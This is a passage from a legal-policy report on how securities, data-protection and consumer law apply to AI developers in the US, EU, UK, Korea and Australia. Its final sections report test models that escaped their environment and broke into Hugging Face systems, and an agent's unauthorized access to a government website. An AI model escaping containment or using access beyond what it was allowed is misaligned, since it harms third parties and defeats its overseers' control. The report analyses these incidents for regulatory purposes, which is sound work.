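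The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to look for conflicts of this kind whenever they used "covered technology" with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and telling the customer about it would not have been enough. The brokerage in the example would have had to change what its model optimized for or stop using it.

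Industry groups and the two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the definition was far too broad. It covered any analytical or computational method that predicts or guides investment behavior, which could include a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. They also argued that the SEC was abandoning its usual reliance on disclosure and exceeding its authority, and that testing so many tools would be expensive.

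The objection to the definition was strong, because a firm could have spent more time documenting harmless calculators than correcting a manipulative app. The argument for disclosure is less convincing when software adapts to each customer, since a sentence about conflicts does little to protect a customer from an alert designed to get that person to trade. The SEC could have written a narrower rule for software that promotes trading.

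The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. A year earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down separate SEC rules for private funds and read narrowly a statute on which the proposal also relied. President Trump had then appointed a new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins. Even without the proposed rule, an adviser that secretly tunes a model to favor its own profits violates its duty to clients. The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* had already treated the Delphia and Global Predictions orders as a guide to what the SEC could do under its existing rules.

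### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must normally file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026. In it, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

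The most specific safety disclosure concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterward. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
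- On November 2, it added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed the statement about current models.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing therefore made public an important safety judgment that outsiders might otherwise have learned later. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, an outside evaluator, had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted material it thought could help competitors.

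It is unclear whether the SEC prompted the changes. The agency normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before it publishes its correspondence with the company, and Anthropic's took effect on November 18.

### Liability for what the filing contains

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. It is also liable for leaving out a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. Directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

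According to Anthropic (2026), the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $60 after investors discovered a material misstatement, a buyer who still held the shares could claim up to $23 per share. Claims could total about $22.5 billion if every buyer did so. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

Warnings can also mislead investors. A federal appeals court in California let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for warning that data problems could happen when, according to the investors, they already had. By that reasoning, a company that has already missed an acceleration should not warn that it "may" miss one. That would explain Anthropic's November 2 change, though the company does not appear to have given a reason.

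Forecasts get less legal protection in an initial public offering than they do afterward. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Courts have a similar doctrine of their own, so an investor suing over a forecast in one of those offerings would not win automatically. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, its later forecasts can qualify for the statutory protection. Even if such a forecast lacked adequate warnings, investors would have to prove that the company actually knew it was false, not just that it was reckless. Disclosure law therefore gives a developer less reason to be candid after its initial public offering, as its models become more capable.

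Anthropic's statement about the threshold is also partly an opinion. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a company can be liable under Section 11 for stating an opinion it does not sincerely hold, or for omitting facts about the basis for an opinion if the omission misleads a reasonable investor. Either would be hard to prove here. Anthropic reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, while METR used the private version of the same report to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned the other way. The SEC cannot resolve that disagreement the way it could determine whether Presto's orders needed human involvement.

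The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that its main concern was the accuracy of material information, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). He did not name any companies. Existing guidance on AI is not binding. SEC staff said in 2024 that companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, and an advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define AI and disclose how their boards oversee it.

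### Risks to people who are not investors

Securities law does not require a company to reduce a risk that it has described accurately. For example, Anthropic's plan to record critical AI development work and look for concerning behavior by employees and models comes from its own policy, not the SEC's rules. Investors might be able to sue if Anthropic misled them about following that plan, but they could not sue under securities law just because the plan was inadequate.

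Investors may not demand more safety either, since they can read an alarming disclosure as good news. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the filing plays down the danger. If so, investors could see an announcement that AI is doubling the pace of research as a sign that the plan is working. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the threshold disclosure, Anthropic expected 825 million shares to be sold at $70 to $78 each. The final offering was larger and the price higher. Many things affect demand for shares, but the disclosure did not deter buyers.

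The law also measures importance from an investor's point of view. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a model that would add $3 billion to its value but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. The model therefore has a positive expected return for shareholders, even though its expected damage exceeds the value it would add. The developer's duty to investors concerns the $1 billion, and the other $4 billion matters only if it could affect the company, for example by provoking new regulation.

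Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. That duty comes from corporate law, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by the company's models cannot do so unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, that was about 24,000 shares.

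## What have regulators outside the United States done with existing law?

Foreign regulators have relied mostly on data-protection law to act against AI developers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers almost anything an organization does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting someone's posts to train a model and generating an answer about that person.

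A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. A developer that scrapes the web cannot ask everyone for consent, so AI companies usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must show that their purpose is lawful and specific, that they need the data for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. They must also tell people what they are doing.

Under the GDPR, national authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to stop using the data immediately, without asking a judge. The law also covers a company with no office in the EU if it offers services to people there or monitors their behavior.

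### Italy's three blocks

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has ordered the makers of three chatbots to stop processing Italians' data.

| Chatbot | Date of the block | Main objections | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2, 2023 | No legal basis, a poor privacy policy and no age checks | €5 million (April 2025) | The company appealed, and no ruling appears to be public |
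| ChatGPT | March 30, 2023 | No legal basis for training, too little information for users and no age checks | €15 million (November 2024) | A court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | January 30, 2025 | The companies denied that EU law applied to them | None announced | The block was still in force in March 2026 |

The US company Luka makes Replika, a companion chatbot. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, said in its May 2025 press release *AI* that Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages. The Garante also found Luka's later age checks inadequate and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained Replika's model.

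The ChatGPT block came ten days after a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI closed the service to Italians and offered to make changes, and on April 11 the Garante agreed to lift the block if OpenAI met certain conditions. ChatGPT returned later that month, after OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to keep conversations out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with these changes, which seems right given how quickly they followed.

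On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante blocked them the day it received the reply, according to its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The order covers the companies' own processing of Italians' data. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an Italian business could still download a model and run it on its own computers.

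### Why a court annulled the ChatGPT fine

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company that operates across the EU and has an office there deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where its main EU office is. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and the Irish authority formally recognized the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024.

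The Garante imposed its fine nearly nine months later. It sent Ireland the files on violations it considered continuing and kept those it considered complete. In March 2026 the Court of Rome held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had not made a final decision when Ireland took over, and the court saw no basis for treating completed violations differently. It relied on a non-binding 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

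The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because its jurisdiction over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which OpenAI set up after the conduct (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). If they are right, nobody can now punish violations that OpenAI completed during the launch.

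The ruling also lets a company under investigation move the cases against it to a single lead authority by opening an EU office. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU office. By the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognized a month before the first fine, every pending national case would have to move. This is a serious flaw if the lead authority, in Ireland or elsewhere, cannot punish the earlier conduct. It matters less for emergency blocks, because the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent temporary measures.

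The Cross-Border Data Forum called the ChatGPT fine the only final decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, though this seems to leave out the Replika fine. Even counting that fine, three years of investigations by many authorities had produced very few decisions.

### Pauses in training

Regulators have changed company practices more by stopping a company early and negotiating. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed nearly a year later, in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details. That month a German appeals court refused a consumer group's request to stop the training, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

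The Irish authority also went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended within weeks.

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data for AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance. It doubted that legitimate interests could justify using sensitive data, and objected that Meta had explained its new use of the data badly, made it hard to opt out and included children's posts. The fine was trivial for Meta, but the company complied. The authority lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out data from anyone under 18.

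South Korea has gone further and ordered a company to destroy a model. Alipay, a Chinese payments company, had built a model for Apple that scored how likely customers were to lack the money for a purchase. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had given Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent. In January 2025 Korea's privacy commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. The order closely resembles the FTC's deletion orders, although the commission could impose it without Alipay's agreement.

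The Korean commission treated DeepSeek more gently than Italy did. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 at the commission's recommendation. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without consent, and told DeepSeek to have the prompts destroyed. Downloads resumed in late April. Much of the difference is probably because DeepSeek cooperated in Korea, whereas in Italy it had disputed that the law applied.

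### Why the Clearview orders have been hard to enforce

Clearview AI, a US company, collects pictures of faces from the internet and turns them into a searchable database. A customer uploads a photo and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion images and sells access mainly to police forces and other government bodies.

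| Place | Order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Greece and France (2022) | €20 million fine in each country, with orders to delete data | Clearview did not pay, and France added €5.2 million for non-compliance |
| Netherlands (2024) | €30.5 million fine, with further penalties if the violations continued | Clearview said that EU privacy law did not apply to it |
| UK (2022) | £7.5 million fine and an order to delete UK residents' data | Clearview appealed, and the case is still going on |
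| Australia (2021) | Order to stop collecting Australians' images and delete existing ones | Clearview lost most of an appeal, then dropped it |

The EU fines against Clearview total nearly €100 million. The privacy group noyb reports that Clearview has neither challenged nor obeyed the decisions. The company has no European office or assets that an authority could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could expose the managers to arrest if they travel to Europe, which may worry them more than the fines.

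Australia's privacy commissioner announced in August 2024 that further action against Clearview was not warranted. The order still stands, but nobody has shown that Clearview deleted the images.

The UK case has taken longest because Clearview contested it. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The higher tribunal held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behavior of UK residents, and that serving foreign police does not put the company beyond UK law.

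The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on October 19–21, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled yet. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and, if only the customers monitor anyone, whether Clearview is exempt from the law because those customers are foreign governments. The campaign group Privacy International argues that only governments can claim such an exemption.

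Clearview also argues that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is plausible because a photo of a face often does not show where the person lives, so Clearview might have to delete many other people's data to be sure of removing UK residents.

Four and a half years after the fine, the ICO and Clearview are still arguing about jurisdiction. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

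### When a model itself contains personal data

If a company deletes a training set but keeps the model, whether data-protection law still applies depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Ireland asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position, and the board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

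The board rejected a general rule. Some models plainly contain personal data, such as one that a developer has tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Others may have "absorbed" information about people in their weights although nobody intended it. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for everyone whose data went into it:

- someone could extract a person's data from the model directly;
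- someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

An authority must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost of an attack and the available technology.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on scraped web pages, and testers find a prompt that makes it output a private citizen's home address. The model is not anonymous. If the developer adds a filter that reliably blocks addresses and keeps the model on its own servers, it has a better argument that the model is anonymous. If it publishes the weights, the filter does little to make the model anonymous, because anyone can run the model without it. The developer must also reconsider whether the model is anonymous as extraction methods improve.

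If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the data. If that part cannot be erased separately, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, which depends on factors including the danger to individuals, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

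This approach is close to what Wilf-Townsend proposes for American courts, and it avoids the "no bad bytes" problem. But the opinion leaves many decisions to each national authority, and no European authority appears to have ordered a developer to erase a general-purpose model.

The board also considered companies that deploy a model someone else trained. If the model still contains personal data, the deployer should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, and cannot ignore a court's or regulator's finding against the developer. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not make later use unlawful. A developer could therefore take data unlawfully, make the model anonymous and let its customers use the result. An authority could still punish the developer for the training, but it would have little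 power to act against the customers.

### Automated scores and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this provision much more useful against scoring systems.

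The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, SCHUFA would not have the duties that apply to automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The duties can therefore fall on the company that built the scoring system. Mobley is seeking a similar result against Workday in the United States.

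The test depends on what the score's user does with the score in practice. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score draws strongly on it, but a bank whose loan officers often overrule the score may not. Proving which kind of bank it is requires evidence about many decisions.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the firm must explain intelligibly which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

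That could be more useful to a refused borrower than an American adverse action notice, in which the lender doesn't have to explain what would have changed the decision. But the American notice is easier to get, because the customer in Austria had to ask and then go to court.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude such information.

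### Consumer and competition law in Europe

Besides data protection law, regulators have applied consumer law to AI. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The FTC takes a similar view of companies that understate how often their models hallucinate.

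CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes competition law as a backdoor way to govern AI in the EU. It also notes that the EU's law on harmful online content covers AI on platforms but not standalone chatbots. Like the American laws, these laws apply to particular kinds of companies or conduct, and a chatbot can fall outside all of them.

### The UK relies on its existing regulators

In March 2023 the UK government published five principles for AI, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. It asked each regulator to apply them within its own field and did not propose an AI act. The principles had no legal force. The government said it might later require regulators to take them into account, but did not do so.

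The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has used its powers most directly. In February 2024 it ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. It had also threatened to block Snap's My AI chatbot over the company's assessment of risks to children, but closed that case in May 2024 after Snap improved the assessment. In February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI over Grok generating sexualized images of real people.

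A 2025 act of Parliament loosened one of the rules the ICO enforces. It lets organizations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them ask for human review. Decisions that rely on sensitive data remain more restricted. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings of the EU court, so SCHUFA does not bind them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority decided not to write rules specifically for AI. It relies on its existing requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers responsible for what happens in their areas. It also lets firms test AI products under its supervision. This approach covers a bank's use of a model well, because the bank already answers to the regulator, but it covers the model's developer much less.

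The Competition and Markets Authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the largest technology companies to AI developers, and examined several as possible mergers. It concluded that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a full review. It cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of another developer, Inflection. Since April 2025 the authority, unlike the FTC, has also been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court.

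The UK medicines regulator treats AI as a medical device on much the same grounds as the FDA. It has tested a few products in a program called AI Airlock, in which it works with developers to find out what evidence a new kind of device needs. In September 2025 it set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the "wait-and-see" approach of the government and financial regulators exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It criticised the authorities more for not using their existing powers than for lacking powers. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer rules apply to AI and what senior managers must know about the models their firms use. It also asked the authorities to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks, and the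 government to use an existing power to bring important AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision.

In September another parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The Labour government had promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed such a law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has now indicated that international principles should come before legislation, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). In a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. The existing regulators will therefore remain responsible for some time, and none of them can stop a developer from releasing a model merely because it is dangerous.

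### Australia drops its plan for an AI law

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight, but it left them out of the national AI plan it published in December 2025. It chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, and to set up an AI safety institute to advise the regulators.

Some of those laws work well on familiar conduct. In October 2025 the consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it raised subscription prices when it added its Copilot assistant. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had hidden the option of keeping the old plan, without Copilot, from about 2.7 million customers. As in many American deception cases, the claim hardly depends on how the AI works.

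Existing law has been harder to apply to facial recognition. In 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner found that Bunnings, a hardware chain, had unlawfully scanned customers' faces to look for known offenders. A tribunal partly reversed that decision in February 2026, accepting that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to fight serious retail crime. But it also found that the company had not informed customers properly. The FTC's similar case against Rite Aid never received that kind of review.

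### How this compares with American practice

Foreign data-protection authorities can act much faster than the FTC. Italy's authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company, while the FTC filed its Rite Aid case more than three years after the company stopped using facial recognition. The FTC can ask a court for an urgent injunction, but it has seldom done so against an AI developer. An authority that acts quickly may know little about the service it blocks. Final decisions have been no faster in Europe, where the Garante took 20 months to fine OpenAI and then lost the case.

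The foreign authorities can also regulate developers more directly. Most of the American laws fall mainly on deployers, but data-protection law applies to training, so an authority can take action against OpenAI or Meta before a customer has done anything wrong. However, the law applies only because the training involves personal data. If a model could help people break into computer networks and its training data included programmers' names, an authority could require the developer to deal with the names, but the model would be just as good at hacking afterward. The EU wrote its AI Act partly to cover such dangers, and the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not personal data is involved.

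Foreign laws allow stronger remedies than U.S. law. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a GDPR fine of up to €800 million, while the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. But Clearview has not paid its EU fines, a court has annulled OpenAI's, and Luka has appealed its fine. American settlements are often smaller, but most have lasted because the companies agreed to them. One exception is the Rytr order, which the FTC itself set aside after changing its position.

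## Can consumer-protection law reach safety failures at frontier AI companies?

The United States has no general data-protection law that would let an authority intervene while a developer is training or testing a model. The FTC is instead using Section 5 to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI models acting out of control. Section 5 protects consumers, and how far it covers harm that a model does to third parties before it goes on sale is uncertain.

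### The investigation

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). It had begun that summer, before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had got out of their test environment. The models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a New York Post account, reported in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度* that the disclosure sped up the investigation.

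By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. Most of those they had investigated were not known to have caused real-world harm (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but would say only that they concerned possible consumer-protection violations. The documents sought are relevant to both halves of Section 5. Investigators can compare the marketing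 with the safeguards to look for deception, and use the incident records to look for injury.

OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

On October 26, while Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. It also expected more government scrutiny than its rivals. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the new demands appeared to confirm this expectation. The evidence that Anthropic was singled out is thin, because OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had also been told to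 testify. No later steps in the investigation appear to be public.

A senior FTC official said that existing law was enough and that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything at this stage, according to Wallstreetcn. The official said the investigation also included METR, the outside evaluator. The FTC was hiring technologists for the work after dismissing some of the technologists who joined under Lina Khan.

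### Safety promises as enforceable claims

A deception case would depend on whether a developer's practice differed from what it had told the public. General slogans provide weak support for such a case. Florida opened a lawsuit against OpenAI with a screenshot of the phrase "built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's website, according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could defend the phrase by showing that its engineers had thought about safety. The phrase also describes a released product, so a failure to contain a different, unreleased model does not prove it false.

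A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. Suppose a developer states in its published safety policy that it tests its models' hacking ability only on machines without an internet connection. If its records show that 40 of 200 tests used connected machines, the statement was false whether or not any model misbehaved.

The developer would argue that the falsehood was not material, because hardly anyone reads a safety policy before subscribing to a chatbot. But few people read privacy policies either, and the FTC has treated those as enforceable promises for more than twenty years. The agency also presumes that express claims are material.

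The comparison with privacy is imperfect because a privacy policy protects the reader's own data, while a promise about containing test models mostly protects other people. The FTC would probably do better to base its case on business customers. A bank that plans to give a model access to its internal network has an obvious reason to care whether the developer can contain its models.

The developers promised in the White House accord of September 29 to prevent unintended hacking. The accord is voluntary, but a company that advertised the promise while ignoring it could also face a deception charge. The charge could not cover incidents that predate the promise, such as the one at Hugging Face. A later breach would not by itself prove deception, because a company can sincerely try to keep the promise and fail.

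Publishing safety incidents helps a developer defend against claims of deception, but it also creates a record that the developer knew about the danger, which could support a claim of negligence or unfairness. Downing (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* that Florida used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence when it asked a judge to restrict the company.

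### Is a failed test an unfair practice?

An unfairness claim does not require a false statement, so the FTC could bring one against a developer that promised nothing. The FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. It would also have to show that testing an unreleased model is an act or practice "in or affecting commerce".

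If a developer argues that a test is internal research because it hasn't sold or offered the model to anyone, the FTC should win the point. The FTC has long treated internal conduct as a practice. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel company for poor computer security after hackers stole guests' payment-card data. Wyndham objected that it was itself a victim, and the court replied that a company can still be responsible for harm it could foresee. Testing is also a normal part of making a commercial product, and a test that disrupts another company's servers plainly affects commerce.

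The injured consumers are harder to identify. Wyndham's guests were its customers, but Hugging Face is a company and had bought nothing from OpenAI that mattered to the incident. The FTC protects businesses when they buy things, as in its case over the "Active Listening" advertising service. It has less reason to treat a company as a consumer when another firm damages its computers. A developer could also argue that the FTC should leave such incidents to the separate law against computer break-ins that Congress passed in 1986. But that law mostly punishes intentional access, which is difficult to prove when a model did something its developer did not want.

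The FTC could answer by focusing on Hugging Face's users rather than the company. If a model exposed their private files or locked them out of their accounts, the people harmed would be ordinary consumers, and they would not need to be OpenAI's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld an unfairness judgment against a website that let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who had never dealt with the website.

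The facts of the Hugging Face incident are in one way more favorable to the FTC than those in *Neovi*, because OpenAI was running the model itself, whereas criminals committed the fraud in *Neovi*. The Commission's reasons for dropping its case against Rytr concern a toolmaker's responsibility for its users, so they do not protect OpenAI. Ferguson seems to agree. In September he suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026).

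A 2006 amendment extends Section 5 of the FTC Act to injuries in other countries if important conduct took place in the United States. It could cover incidents like the one mentioned in Florida's court filing, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health department's website.

People whose data sits on a third party's server cannot reasonably avoid a break-in by a model they have never heard of, so the dispute would be about injury and benefits. A developer would argue that it tests models for hacking ability to prevent worse incidents after release, and that a safe test environment may not show what a model would do in the world. That is a strong argument for testing, but the FTC would be challenging the failure to use better containment. If better containment would have cost $2 million and delayed a release by a week, the benefit of leaving it out was saving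 that money and time. The public does not know what better containment would have cost in the actual incidents, or how much consumers lost. Without evidence of real losses, the FTC's case could fail even if a judge accepted everything else.

### A small chance of a very large harm

The 2026 incidents worried people partly because a more capable model might do far more damage. Section 5 covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, and under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. It is doubtful that a remote risk of catastrophe qualifies.

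The FTC's best precedent is *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors with a defect that could make hot fuel spurt from the tank. Over several decades, the defect burned about a dozen people, one of them fatally, across some 1.3 million tractors, or fewer than one injury for every 100,000 tractors. The Commission still found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning owners effectively, because the injuries were grave and a warning would have cost little.

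The Commission later drew a general rule from such cases. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, it reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if that injury is improbable. An appeals court paused the order that November. It rejected the Commission's reading because the judges did not think the word "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. Their ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but the objection follows the ordinary meaning of the word.

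The tractor case also helps the FTC less than it seems to. The risk to each owner was tiny, but with more than a million tractors in use, someone was nearly certain to get hurt, and people already had been. Suppose a developer runs a test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, which is substantial, but the test will probably hurt nobody.

The FTC could reply that the law concerns practices, not single tests. If the developer ran 1,000 such tests a year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent in a year and 50 percent in seven years. An injury with even odds is much easier to call likely. But the FTC would have difficulty proving the 1 in 10,000 risk per test. Engineers can count how many farmers were burned, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate,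 and experts would give a judge very different estimates.

A more practical approach would base the complaint on smaller harms rather than the catastrophe. If a developer's models had repeatedly broken into outside systems, the FTC could argue that another break-in was likely and would injure ordinary users. An order to contain test models properly would reduce the risk of both small and large accidents. This approach would not help if there were no smaller incidents first, as with a model that behaves well in every test and causes harm only once.

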